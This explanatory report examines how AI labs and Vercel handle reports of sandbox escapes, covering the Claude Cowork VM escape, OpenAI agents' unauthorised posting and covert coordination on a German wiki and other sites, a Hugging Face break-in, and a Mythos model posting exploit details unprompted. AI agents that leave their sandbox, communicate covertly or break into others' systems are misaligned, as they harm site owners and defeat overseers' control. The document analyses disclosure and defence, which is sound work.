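On July 23, 2026, Accomplish AI described how Claude Cowork could escape the virtual machine that confines it on a user's Mac. Working on their own computer, its researchers connected one folder to a new session and sent a short message. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Claude Cowork could escape its local VM and read credentials*, the agent then read and changed files all over the Mac without any permission prompt.

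The escape depended on two weaknesses. A recently published flaw in Linux, the operating system inside the virtual machine, let the agent take full control there. The virtual machine also had access to far more of the Mac's files than the folder the user had chosen.

Accomplish says Anthropic closed the report as informative because the Linux flaw fell within a 30-day window for newly disclosed vulnerabilities and the remaining points were extra hardening. SOCRadar's *SharedRoot* (2026) similarly reports that Anthropic considered the recommendations "defense-in-depth", meaning extra layers behind the main protection. Anthropic doesn't appear to have explained the decision publicly.

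A window for new flaws in other people's software is sensible. Without one, bounty hunters could report each new Linux flaw to every company that uses Linux before any of them had time to install the fix. But the window only helps decide who gets paid, and it is temporary. Linux developers fixed this flaw in mid-June, so a 30-day window starting then would have ended about a week before Accomplish published.

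The hardening argument is much weaker because of Anthropic's public description of Cowork. In its May engineering account, Anthropic described a virtual machine that could see the user's chosen folder and Claude's own settings folder, and "nothing else on the host". It listed six protections. Two were supposed to hold even if the agent took full control of the virtual machine, and Anthropic had deliberately kept the other four minimal because the outer ones would provide most of the protection. Accomplish took full control of the virtual machine and escaped from it.

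TechRadar's *It's not just OpenAI models escaping and running riot* reports that Accomplish recommended, among other things, sharing only the folders that the user had connected. That would have made Cowork behave as Anthropic said it did. Anthropic's description may have been accurate for the first version of Cowork and become wrong when the product later changed. A user who read the description in May had no way to tell whether it was accurate.

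Accomplish said that about 500,000 Mac users were exposed. Techzine treats this, probably rightly, as the company's estimate of how many people were potentially vulnerable. It isn't clear how Accomplish got the number, and Anthropic doesn't seem to have confirmed it. Wynne's *There is a sandbox escape vulnerability in Anthropic’s Claude Cowork* quotes a story in The Hacker News that describes these users as "affected prior to it being patched", but the same story reports that Anthropic closed the report without a fix. SOCRadar found no confirmed attacks, so the figure is best read as a rough count of people running Cowork on their own Macs, none of whom is known to have lost anything.

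Most affected users may no longer be at risk. After the report, Anthropic released a version of Cowork that runs in the cloud by default, where an agent that escaped its sandbox would not reach the user's Mac. Anthropic's help page for administrators confirms the default. Nothing public shows whether Accomplish's report prompted the change or Anthropic had already planned it.

According to The Next Web, anyone who still runs Cowork locally has to secure it themselves by changing how the virtual machine works. Anthropic argued in its engineering account that office workers shouldn't have to judge technical commands. Those workers are even less likely to reconfigure a virtual machine. A company's security staff would do better, but they have no list of affected Cowork versions to check against, and the escape has no CVE of its own. Their software also can't monitor activity inside the virtual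 machine.

Anthropic had a better reason for rejecting an earlier report about Cowork on Windows. The security company Armadin filed it on March 20, and Anthropic declined it four days later because the attacker would already need to be running code on the user's computer. SiliconANGLE's *Armadin details full sandbox escape in Claude Cowork but Anthropic disputes risk* (2026) explains that the attack gave full control inside the virtual machine and removed its network limits.

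An attacker in that position can usually read the user's files without touching Cowork. Armadin had a point about visibility, since the virtual machine gives an intruder a place to work that security software can't monitor. But the sandbox exists mainly to contain the agent, and Armadin's attack started outside it. Anthropic's reason for declining the March report therefore doesn't apply to Accomplish's attack, which started with the agent inside the sandbox and reached the user's files.

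### What a closing status decides

A closing status mainly settles the business between the lab and the researcher. It gives much less information about the flaw:

| | Duplicate | Informative |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | Usually none, and if staff found the flaw first, no outsider is likely to get a bounty | Usually none, unless the company reopens the report |
| Credit | Usually goes to whoever reported first | Usually none from the company |
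| Repair | May be finished, planned or not yet started | The company sees no need for one, but may still change the product |
| Users' knowledge | Depends on whether the company publishes a notice | Often depends on whether the researcher publishes |

A report can be closed as a duplicate whether or not the flaw has been fixed. Anthropic had already fixed the March flaw when it closed Guan's report. But when it closes a report about permission prompts as a duplicate because it is still working on a general fix, users remain exposed. A researcher who receives only the label can't tell whether the flaw has been fixed, and should ask.

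Labs can hardly avoid refusing to pay for duplicates. If they paid everyone who reported a known flaw, people would share their findings and file them several times. But this means a researcher can do careful work and earn nothing because an employee found the same flaw a week earlier. This will presumably happen more often as AI tools help labs find more of their own flaws.

Public credit costs the lab almost nothing. Anthropic could have thanked Guan alongside bendrucker in the advisory for the November flaw, since Guan had tested it in the product that most people use. Credit matters most to researchers who don't get paid, and it gives them a reason to keep reporting privately.

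An informative status should also make it easier for the researcher to publish, because there is no fix to wait for if the lab has decided that nothing needs repair. Under its rules, Anthropic still asks researchers to get written confirmation before they reveal that a flaw exists, which is hard to reconcile with a decision that the report needs no action. In the Cowork case, Accomplish's publication was how most local users could have learned that their files were exposed.

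### Is a public code change enough?

Anthropic answered the complaint about the March flaw by saying that anyone could view the repair. It said in May that it had published the sandbox library's code so that outsiders could audit the boundary, which is more openness than many companies offer. If Anthropic is right about which version contained the fix, the flaw was also gone from Claude Code within four days of the code change.

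Automatic updates strengthen Anthropic's case, because a user whose copy of Claude Code updates itself gets the fix without having to read a notice. Announcing every flaw would also alert attackers while some users still haven't updated. A lab may find hundreds of minor bugs with its own AI tools, and if it issued a notice for each one, people would soon start ignoring them.

An unannounced fix in public code is unlikely to warn users. They would have to follow the library's repository, notice one change among many, recognise that it closed a security flaw, and know that Claude Code contained the library. Hardly any users will do this. Attackers have a much better reason to, since they can study a fix to work out what was wrong before it, and AI tools make that quick. Between March 27 and March 31, anyone who understood the change could have learned of a flaw that Claude Code's users could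 not yet avoid by updating.

Automatic updates stop attackers from using the flaw again, but a password stolen before the update still works until somebody changes it. To decide whether to change it, a user needs to know that the sandbox had failed, for how long, and under which settings.

A sandbox with a flaw in its network limits still protects files outside the user's folder. It also still stops most accidents, since an agent that isn't under attack is unlikely to stumble on the flaw. Guan therefore went too far in one respect when he told Lyons, "Shipping a sandbox with a hole is worse than not shipping one." His reason was that a user without a sandbox at least knows that there is no boundary. But a flawed sandbox does more harm than good only for people who relied on it to take risks they would otherwise have avoided.

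There are probably quite a few such people, though. People who chose strict network limits had presumably thought about what they wanted to keep from getting out. They are the users most likely to have trusted the agent with something valuable, and who most needed to hear that the limits had failed.

Guan's request was modest: he thinks it is reasonable for a vendor not to issue CVEs, but told Lyons that "the advisory is a must". He seems to be right about flaws in a security boundary. An advisory gives attackers little help once the fix is public and most copies of the software have updated. Avoiding too many notices is a reason to leave out minor bugs, but a failure to enforce a limit that the user deliberately set is rarely minor.

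Anthropic has published advisories like this for Claude Code before. GitLab's *CVE-2026-24052* (2026) covers a flaw in how Claude Code checked whether a site was trusted, which could have led it to contact an attacker's site without the user's consent. The flaw was in Claude Code's own code and received a CVE under its name. The consequences for a user were much like those of the two sandbox flaws.

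A public notice about the March flaw would have taken little work, as an older advisory in GitLab's *CVE-2025-55284* (2025) shows. In that advisory, from August 2025, Anthropic explained in a few sentences that an attacker could have made Claude Code read a file and send its contents out without the user's confirmation. It thanked the researcher by username, said that users with automatic updates already had the fix, and named the first fixed version. A similar notice for the March flaw would have needed one more sentence, telling users with affected settings to consider changing any passwords and keys that the agent could have reached since October.

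## Who takes reports that a lab's own model has got out?

An advisory is little use for an internal sandbox because there are no customers to warn. The first evidence that a model has acted outside the sandbox may appear on someone else's website. In late August 2026, a small group of researchers found thousands of messages from AI agents on a German wiki for programmers and concluded that the agents belonged to OpenAI.

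### Traces on other people's websites

The group included Sydney Von Arx, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Nightingale, and Cormac Slade Byrd, a quantitative trader who had moved into AI research. They were searching the internet for signs of unauthorised behaviour by AI agents, according to Seetharaman and Satter's *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. They counted more than 15,000 edits by agents since May on the wiki, DseWiki. People had edited the site only about 20 times in the previous decade, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026).

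Most of the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that suggested OpenAI, but anyone could have chosen them. Server logs connected much of the activity to Microsoft's Azure cloud, which OpenAI sometimes uses, but so do many other companies. A better clue was that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people connected with OpenAI visited the wiki (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*). Two people familiar with the matter also told Reuters that OpenAI officials had known about the episode for weeks.

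The researchers took their report to Reuters without giving OpenAI advance notice. OpenAI asked to read it before publication, but Reuters and the researchers declined. OpenAI replied that it couldn't respond meaningfully to a report it hadn't seen. Reuters published the story on September 4, and the next day OpenAI acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed the episode.

The researchers had little reason to wait for a fix, because the activity had apparently stopped and OpenAI had already had weeks to tell people. But they took a risk by publishing first, since OpenAI had the records that could have proved them wrong. The leak requilence warned about in 2025 also looked convincing until OpenAI explained that its model had hallucinated the text.

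Other people soon used the published data to look for more sites. Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher, gave the data to his AI agent and told it to search for the same odd names and phrases, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). On September 9, Satter and Seetharaman's *OpenAI’s rogue agents used at least 10 more sites for unauthorized comms* described the findings of six investigators or groups. Three had posted them on social media, and three had shared them privately with Reuters.

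The counts that week varied:

| Who looked | Websites with suspected traces |
|---|---|
| Von Arx's group | 23 not previously reported |
| Andrew Yoon of CivAI, a nonprofit | 18 not previously disclosed |
| Swarmchasers, a group of volunteers on the chat service Discord | At least 14, many with only a handful of posts |
| Kenneth DeGraff, a software developer | At least 10 |

The lists overlap, so adding them up would count some entries twice. Reuters couldn't verify every claim, but all the investigators it spoke to agreed that the total was above ten. The sites included a chemistry wiki set up by a high school teacher and services run by two universities.

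Many of the investigators matched text or usernames from DseWiki with those on other sites, or looked for attempts to answer the same obscure questions. Some traced the activity to Azure. A close match is good evidence that the same group of agents used both sites, but it doesn't show who ran the agents. The case against OpenAI on the smaller sites therefore rests largely on its admission about the wiki. As of September 10, the wiki was the only one of these sites OpenAI had acknowledged, and volunteers hadn't traced most of the new ones to any company.

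OpenAI didn't tell Reuters how many sites its agents had used or why it had kept quiet. It said it was reviewing its agents' activity more broadly and had found nothing else as severe or as large as the Hugging Face break-in in July.

OpenAI also gave no direct answer when Reuters asked whether it was contacting the sites' owners. Helmut Leitner, who hosts six of the affected wikis, including DseWiki, said the company had not been in touch. By then the person who runs DseWiki had spent hours cleaning up after the agents. OpenAI doesn't appear to have published when it notified any of the owners, so it isn't clear whether the others first heard from OpenAI or from reporters.

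It's debatable whether these agents had escaped from anything. Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* that OpenAI had authorised them to use the web, so they didn't need to break out of a sandbox to reach it. The researchers think OpenAI had allowed the agents only to read pages. If OpenAI's systems were supposed to block posting, the agents acted outside their sandbox's boundary, but if OpenAI had only told them not to post, they disobeyed an instruction and no sandbox failed. The owner of a wiki can't tell which of these happened from a list of edits.

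### Why a bounty fits poorly

None of the investigators is publicly known to have reported the traces through an OpenAI bounty programme, and there is no sign that OpenAI paid anyone for them. A report probably would not have qualified.

OpenAI's safety programme covers its products, and agents in training or under test normally aren't products. Its security programme covers flaws in OpenAI's systems. The investigators hadn't found such a flaw, only the results of something that OpenAI had run in private and then apparently stopped, so they had nothing to reproduce.

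Suppose Joan, the researcher from the earlier examples, runs a small wiki and finds 500 strange edits from accounts named after an AI lab. Her evidence is a log with the time of each edit and the address it came from. She can't demonstrate the problem because she has no access to the agents. The lab could compare her log with its own records, and Microsoft could presumably work out which customer had used an Azure address at a given time. A triager who insists on a working proof of concept would close her report before anyone made these checks.

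The confidentiality rules don't suit Joan either. A lab asks bounty hunters to keep quiet while it repairs its own product, but the affected system here is hers. She may want to warn other wiki owners straight away, and she shouldn't need the lab's permission to do that.

Labs have good reason to be careful about paying for this kind of evidence, though, because anyone can write 500 edits and sign them with a lab's name. The lab can't test a log by running it, as it could a working exploit.

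OpenAI has another channel, for reporting security incidents, on the same page as its bounty. A copy of the page asks people to report incidents immediately in an encrypted message. OpenAI says information sent this way "must be shared unconditionally", which presumably means that the sender can't set terms such as a publication date. That would be fine for Joan if she only wanted the edits to stop, but less suitable if she wanted a promise that OpenAI would warn other site owners.

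### One form for many recipients

Someone who finds a possible escape may not know which company to tell. In August 2026, Prime Intellect, a company that builds tools for training AI models, disclosed that agents had gained web access in a test meant to be offline. It complained that there was no central place to report such findings. A failure like this may concern the model's developer, the test's author and whoever maintains the sandbox software, so a report to one of them may not reach the others.

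*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) had proposed a partial solution in June. The researchers first compared 12 systems for reporting problems with AI. The bounty forms from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI accepted reports of vulnerabilities, while a separate OpenAI form for reporting content covered safety incidents. The forms also differed widely in how much information they requested, with seven fields in OpenAI's bounty form on Bugcrowd and 53 in the form from MITRE ATLAS, a project that catalogues attacks on AI systems. The researchers found little evidence that AI developers share the reports they receive with competitors, even when a flaw might affect several companies' models.

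FLARE-AI is an open-source web form that accepts flaws, hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents involving any AI system. It begins with three yes-or-no questions:

- Has the problem already caused harm?
- Could someone with bad intentions use it?
- Does it involve child sexual abuse material? (If so, the form directs the person to the proper authorities, because even possessing the evidence can be illegal.)

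The answers determine which questions come next. Only six fields are compulsory, but a reporter can fill in up to 30. The form then produces a report that other organisations' software can read. The reporter can download it without leaving a copy on the server, or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies, databases and coordinators. If the report names a model, the form suggests relevant recipients.

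This would suit Joan much better than a bounty form, since she could report an incident without finding a flaw in anyone's product. But the automatic routing works best when the reporter knows which model was involved. Most of the September volunteers didn't, and would have had to guess which labs to contact. The listed types of recipient don't include the owners of affected websites, so somebody would have to contact them separately.

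There is little evidence so far that FLARE-AI works. Its designers consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They also had security researchers use early versions to report real flaws they had already found. The designers then fixed the problems these sessions exposed, which included unclear terms and questions with no "unknown" option. They have not yet measured whether the form leads to more reports or faster triage.

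A form that can send one report to dozens of organisations might slow triage, because triagers already have too many weak reports. Longpre and colleagues acknowledge that people could abuse the routing if nothing controls access to it. The form also can't make a recipient reply, and the lack of a reply was the main problem for requilence, who had already found the right company.

### Incident databases

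Public databases of AI incidents mostly record events that are already public, so they aren't the central place that Prime Intellect wanted.

The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1613* (2026) concerns an early version of Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview. In a test, Anthropic told the model to get out of a sandbox and contact a researcher. The model did so, then posted details of its exploit on several public websites without being asked. The entry covers only the posting. Anthropic disclosed the event on April 7, and the database created its entry on July 30. The entry relies on a document from Anthropic and two news stories.

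Anyone can submit a report to the database. According to its explanation of "variants", incidents that closely resemble a known case don't need to have been reported elsewhere, "unlike other incidents". The first person to find the German wiki would therefore have had to publish the discovery before the database could list it. People who found similar sites later could probably have filed them as variants.

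The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that uses AI to write its summaries. It had two entries for the wiki episode on the day the Reuters story appeared. The episode began in May 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates its start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates it to spring 2024. Two days later, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) combined the episode with the Hugging Face attack, although OpenAI says the two were unrelated. Someone who counted entries to see how often agents get out would therefore count this episode three times, in three different years.

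These databases are still useful because they keep a record that doesn't depend on the lab, and a careful editor can separate what a model was told to do from what it did unprompted, as an editor at the AI Incident Database did with Mythos. But neither database's editors can search a lab's records, so they can't tell a finder whether a trace is real.

### What OpenAI has promised to disclose

On September 16, OpenAI announced a voluntary process for disclosing misalignment, its term for cases where a model fails to follow human values and safety goals. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams review it. *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026) describes three tracks. OpenAI will publish cases within six business days if they are ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they need a minor investigation. Larger investigations, which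 will generally involve complex cases and third parties, will take longer.

That last rule is understandable, because OpenAI may need to check facts with the other company or let it fix a flaw first, but it means the public will wait longest to hear about incidents that affect outsiders. OpenAI says it may issue an initial notice before it finishes investigating, which would help if it did so routinely. An early private message to the affected owner would help more, and OpenAI could send it before a public account is agreed.

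OpenAI published six incidents along with the process. *Not solved* (Constantin, 2026) reports that all six involved unreleased models or training runs. In some of them, models had uploaded files to public hosting services. The earliest was in October 2025, about eleven months before OpenAI disclosed it. *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* says OpenAI observed all six in the previous six months, so the company may not have noticed the earliest one for some time.

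The process is a real improvement on saying nothing, and employees who are overruled can appeal to senior leadership. But it starts with employees, so an outsider with a log has to persuade someone at OpenAI to flag the case. OpenAI then decides whether to publish.

A lab can also ask outsiders to check its account of an incident. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI invited two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Nolan reports that OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and gave them only a few days in its offices. David Krueger, a professor at the University of Montreal, told her that such groups depend on the lab for access and want to "remain in the company's good graces". A review with those limits can test the lab's account of one incident but is unlikely to turn up others, and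 this one didn't cover the wiki.

### What the law requires

Two laws already require labs to report some incidents. California's took effect on January 1, 2026. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that it covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that it excludes the kind of safety evaluation in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI therefore didn't have to tell the state about the most serious incident of its kind that any lab had disclosed, although the company says it talked to law enforcement and other authorities.

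| | California's law | The EU's AI Act | OpenAI's own process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who hears about it | The Governor's Office of Emergency Services | The EU's AI Office | The public |
| Usual deadline | 15 days after discovery | 15 days, or two for the most severe incidents | Six or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |
| What it covers | Death, injury or catastrophic harm | Serious incidents involving models that pose systemic risk | Misalignment that OpenAI decides to report |
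| Is it compulsory? | Yes | Yes | No |

A law could exempt evaluations from reporting, but only until a model affects someone else's system. Labs deliberately test whether models will misbehave, and they might test less if they had to report every bad result to the state. This reason for an exemption applies only while the effects stay inside the test. If a model breaks into another company, it makes little difference to that company whether the lab was running an evaluation at the time.

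Even that change might not cover the wiki, because the law would still require serious harm. The wiki's operator lost hours of work, and nobody was hurt. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines incidents more broadly, to include events that could have caused harm to people, property or the environment. A reporting duty based on that definition would catch many more early warnings, but it would also produce far more reports, and a regulator would need enough staff to read them.

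State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, told KQED he still thinks it is strong but sees more work to do. The governor had vetoed his first bill, and Wiener had to soften the second to get it passed. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies, told Nolan that the US transparency laws passed so far don't cover events like the wiki episode, and that expanding them would be more durable than relying on voluntary disclosure.

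The EU's rules may reach further. On September 7 the European Commission confirmed that it had received an incident report from OpenAI about the wiki, but it wouldn't say when, so OpenAI may have filed it before or after the Reuters story. It's also unclear whether OpenAI had to file it. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* notes that the EU code of practice OpenAI signed sets deadlines for reporting security breaches and serious harm, and that a wiki full of agents' messages doesn't clearly fit either category.

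After the Hugging Face attack, US representatives Pat Ryan and Greg Casar wrote to ask OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan says the company refused to answer. It was the right question, but no law or subpoena required OpenAI to answer it.

The two laws require labs to inform a public authority, which doesn't necessarily help the owner of an affected website. California also requires a hacked company to reveal a data breach. If a lab's model breaks into another company, the victim may therefore have to tell the public even though the lab doesn't.

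## Does paying for demonstrated escapes work better?

Outside researchers usually have to work out how far they may go when testing a hosted sandbox. In August 2026, the cloud company Vercel invited them to break out of its sandbox and offered up to $1 million in rewards. Vercel isn't an AI lab, but other companies run their AI agents' code in its sandboxes, which do much the same job as those behind ChatGPT and Claude.

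The summer's incidents prompted the challenge. Firerun's *Vercel Puts $1M on the Line to Prove Its Sandbox Holds* (2026) quotes Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, who pointed to the agents that escaped during tests at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. According to The Stack's *Vercel puts $1m on the table for hackers to escape its sandbox*, Rauch wanted more openness about what the most advanced models can do against real safeguards.

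### The rules

Vercel (2026) ran the challenge through HackerOne from August 18 to September 1. Each customer's code runs in a container inside a small virtual machine, on a physical server that Vercel rents from Amazon. A firewall outside the virtual machine controls which sites the code can contact.

Vercel named two boundaries for researchers to attack. The first was the virtual machine, which they could break out of to reach the server, or to read, change or crash another customer's sandbox. The second was the firewall, which they could get past to contact a forbidden site, send data out, or obtain credentials that the firewall is supposed to keep away from the code. Escaping only the container earned nothing, because Vercel doesn't rely on the container for security.

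Rewards ranged from $1,000 for a low-severity flaw to $50,000 for one that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Vercel paid once for each underlying mistake, so nobody could split one flaw into several claims. It also refused to pay for flaws that researchers found only by analysing code, explaining that "to issue a payout, we need to see the boundary break."

### One critical flaw

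Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai won the largest reported reward. He writes in *PwnEscape* that his team found the weakness within three days of the challenge opening. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did much of the reasoning, while people directed the work and decided what counted as evidence.

Rauch confirmed the flaw on October 3. Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) quotes him as saying it was in KVM, the virtualisation software built into Linux, and repeats another outlet's report that Vercel paid $50,000. The details Yibelo published on October 15 showed that the flaw was in Linux's networking code, not KVM. This didn't make the problem smaller, because most large cloud companies rely on the same layer of Linux to keep their customers apart.

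The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) reports that Yibelo read small pieces of the server's memory from Vercel's live sandboxes, which Vercel confirmed. He also crashed a server and took full control of one, but only on his own machines, which he had set up to match Vercel's. According to Vercel, none of the reports it received demonstrated access to customers' files, secrets or application data.

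If Yibelo did receive $50,000, Vercel seems to have paid for what the flaw could do to customers rather than for anything he had taken from them. Antipov (2026) points out in *Из гостевой VM прямо в root* that the size of the reward doesn't prove access to real data. Vercel's rules allowed such a payment because they based rewards on "maximum demonstrable impact". Researchers have much less reason to open customers' files if they can earn the top reward without doing so.

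The live test still put customers' data at some risk. A server's memory can hold data from any customer using it, and someone reading that memory through a flaw like this may not be able to choose what they see. Vercel could accept the risk for itself, but its customers probably had no say. Testing on a copy of the service with no customers would have avoided the problem.

Vercel has published its promised report on the challenge. Yibelo writes that his was the only critical finding in the final tally. The number of valid reports and the total Vercel paid aren't clear from the coverage. After paying $50,000 for the critical flaw, Vercel would have needed at least 38 more reports at $25,000, the most it paid for the next level down, to use up the $1 million pool, so it probably paid well below that. Without the totals, outsiders can't work out what each flaw cost or how much time Vercel's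 staff lost to false alarms.

Some technical details also remain private. Blanco (2026), in *PwnEscape*, reports that pwn.ai has held back the full sequence from reading memory to controlling a server. That seems wise while some servers still lack the fix. Yibelo's team has promised a later post about a separate way past the network restrictions.

### What permission and named boundaries change

Under an ordinary bug bounty, researchers can't be sure how far they can go to prove an escape. Vercel removed most of that doubt by telling them in advance that it wanted them to cross the sandbox boundary. It couldn't give permission on behalf of Amazon, which owns the servers, but renting whole servers at least keeps Amazon's other customers off them.

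Requiring proof of an escape is also fairer when researchers have permission to attempt one. Anyone could start a Vercel sandbox and try to break out of it, so researchers could test their theories legitimately. Under its rule, Vercel will still have missed some real flaws that researchers could explain but not exploit within two weeks.

Naming the boundary prevents several kinds of dispute. Vercel told researchers to assume that code inside a sandbox was hostile and already had full control of the virtual machine. By contrast, Anthropic closed the report about Claude Cowork partly because the attack began with a recently published Linux flaw inside the virtual machine. Under Vercel's rules, the researchers could have assumed that first step, and the dispute would have been about whether the agent got out.

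Vercel also published a list of the kinds of flaw it already knew about. This could save a researcher days of work on something that Vercel would mark as a duplicate. A lab worried about helping attackers could describe a kind of flaw without explaining how to exploit it.

The design still creates some bad incentives. Paying more for greater impact encourages researchers to keep going after they find a flaw, and a prize pool that can run out encourages them to hurry. Vercel could accept both because it had agreed to the attacks. A lab that offered the same payouts without permitting the attacks would mostly be raising the reward for taking risks with other people's data.

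### Paying for a flaw doesn't fix it

Martin (2026), in *Google stopped paying for tails*, argues that demanding proof won't save bug bounties, because checking and repairing flaws is what matters now. He writes for a company that sells security tools, so he has a commercial interest in the answer. But repairs were the slower part of Vercel's challenge.

Vercel needed Linux's developers to repair the weakness for everyone, and they accepted a fix on October 14, nearly eight weeks after Yibelo's team had found it. According to The Hacker News, the fix is deliberately partial, and its author described it as "a defence in depth measure". The companies that package Linux then had to pass it on. *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (Guyot, 2026) reported that by October 19, hosting firms had begun restarting their servers and Debian, a widely used version of Linux, was issuing its own fixes.

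Those companies disagreed on how urgent the problem was. Blanco reports that Linux's developers scored the flaw 9.3 out of 10 and Red Hat scored it 8.8, while Ubuntu listed it as medium. An administrator who relied on Ubuntu's rating might reasonably have delayed the repair.

Yibelo praises Vercel for protecting its customers quickly and warning other providers before the details came out. Rauch's announcement on October 3 is harder to assess. Attackers could learn from it that software many companies share had a serious flaw, 11 days before Linux had a fix. But Rauch gave no technical details, and nobody has reported an attack that used the flaw.

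Many companies that had paid nothing towards the challenge benefited from the repair. This is good for the public, but it means a single company may offer less for flaws in shared software than finding them is worth to everyone. Labs that depend on the same components could fund these rewards jointly.

Repairs can go much faster when the company controls the faulty part. In an earlier challenge, Vercel asked researchers to get past its web firewall, which it could change itself. Vercel's *Our $1 million hacker challenge for React2Shell* (2025) reports that 116 researchers took part, and that the company paid them over $1 million and updated the firewall 20 times in 48 hours.

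But control doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. On October 12, the security startup AIR published a flaw in the network filter of Vercel's sandbox. In *Sandbox vulnerability gives rogue AI agents a path to escape*, Smalley (2026) explains that an agent could leak data through a server the customer had approved, without contacting the attacker's server directly. AIR's co-founder Niv Hoffman said the flaw appeared to have existed for a long time. AIR found no sign that anyone had used it, but couldn't rule that out.

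This kind of flaw fits the network half of Vercel's challenge almost exactly. It isn't public whether AIR entered the challenge, when it reported the flaw, or whether it earned a reward. Hoffman said Vercel had told AIR that it needed time to find a fix because "it's unclear for them right now how it's going to be done." Vercel didn't immediately answer Smalley's request for comment. If AIR reported the flaw during the challenge, the challenge hadn't produced a fix six weeks after the deadline. If AIR reported it later, two weeks of well-paid attacks may have missed a flaw that already existed, unless another researcher had reported it privately.

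### OpenAI's higher rewards

OpenAI raised its bug bounty rewards in early November. *OpenAI Expands AI Security Testing and Raises Bug Bounties* (Ticong, 2026) reports a maximum of nearly $172,000 for exceptional critical flaws, more than three times Vercel's top reward. OpenAI also announced its security sprint with outside researchers.

Neither announcement appears to single out sandboxes. A bypass of Codex's local sandbox could qualify for the higher rewards, and a proven escape from ChatGPT's hosted sandbox presumably could too, but OpenAI doesn't seem to have set a specific reward for either. The sprint could cover the internal sandboxes that the public can't see.

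The maximum is also a poor guide to what a typical flaw will earn. On October 31, Willison (2026) discussed a ChatGPT flaw for which OpenAI had paid $5,000, and called the payment "a bit cheap for a vulnerability this serious". Willison filed the post under "sandboxing", but the flaw seems to have concerned how ChatGPT isolates web content rather than the sandbox where it runs code.

Contests give a better idea of what a demonstrated flaw usually earns. *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026) reports that the Zero Day Initiative's three-day contest in May paid $1,298,250 for 47 new flaws in various companies' products, or about $27,600 each. Advertised contest totals can also mislead. *Zero Day Quest 2025* (Microsoft, 2025) describes a contest that offered up to $4 million for flaws in Copilot and Microsoft's cloud services. Microsoft received more than 600 submissions and awarded a little over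 $1.6 million.

A higher maximum reward may attract better researchers, and it gives them a reason to report a flaw rather than sell it. But they still won't know whether they're allowed to interact with the machine outside the sandbox. An invitation with agreed limits, such as the sprint, would probably help more with that than another $100,000.

### How far the result carries

Vercel's challenge uncovered a serious flaw that affected much of the cloud industry, a good result for two weeks. It's harder to show that the challenge worked better than an ordinary bounty would have, because nobody ran one for the same sandbox over the same two weeks. Yibelo's team had also already studied KVM for another programme, kvmCTF, and might have found the flaw anyway.

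A challenge that finds nothing would be even harder to interpret, because a failed attack doesn't mean that the software is safe. Before opening its sandbox to outsiders, Vercel had an AI model without safeguards try to escape, and it failed. Antipov describes a September experiment in which an AI agent got out of other virtual machines but not out of Firecracker, the kind that Vercel uses. Yibelo's team had found a way in by then. At the May contest, one researcher couldn't get an attack on Codex working in the time allowed, according to Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (2026).

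These products also change constantly. A company can introduce a new flaw the day after a two-week challenge closes, so a contest works best as an addition to a permanent bounty.

Vercel had advantages that a lab wouldn't always have. It sells a sandbox for code it assumes to be hostile, and any customer can start one. A lab could probably run a similar challenge for the hosted sandbox behind its chatbot, ideally on a copy that no customers use. The lab would first have to say publicly where the sandbox's boundary is, which most labs haven't done in much detail.

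The challenge provides no evidence about the internal environments where labs train and test their models. A lab could invite outsiders to attack a copy of one, and they might find software flaws like the one OpenAI's models used in July. But Anthropic's models got online because somebody had left a connection open. Paying researchers to attack a correctly configured copy would not have exposed that mistake, because the copy would not have contained it.

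## How does the labs' handling compare with established disclosure norms?

Most organisations that routinely report flaws in other people's software set a deadline for the repair, and when it runs out they usually publish even if the vendor hasn't finished. Researchers who entered Vercel's challenge knew that it would close on September 1, but those who report a sandbox flaw to Anthropic or OpenAI in the ordinary way aren't told how long a repair should take. Anthropic promises to acknowledge a report within three business days and then to act "promptly". OpenAI aims to acknowledge reports within the same three days, and says it will send updates when it has something noteworthy to share.

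### The standards and the deadlines

Two international standards describe how a vendor should handle a vulnerability report. ISO/IEC 29147:2018 covers dealings with outsiders, such as receiving reports, replying to finders and publishing advisories. ISO/IEC 30111:2019 covers internal work, from verifying the flaw to releasing a remedy. Neither sets a deadline for the fix.

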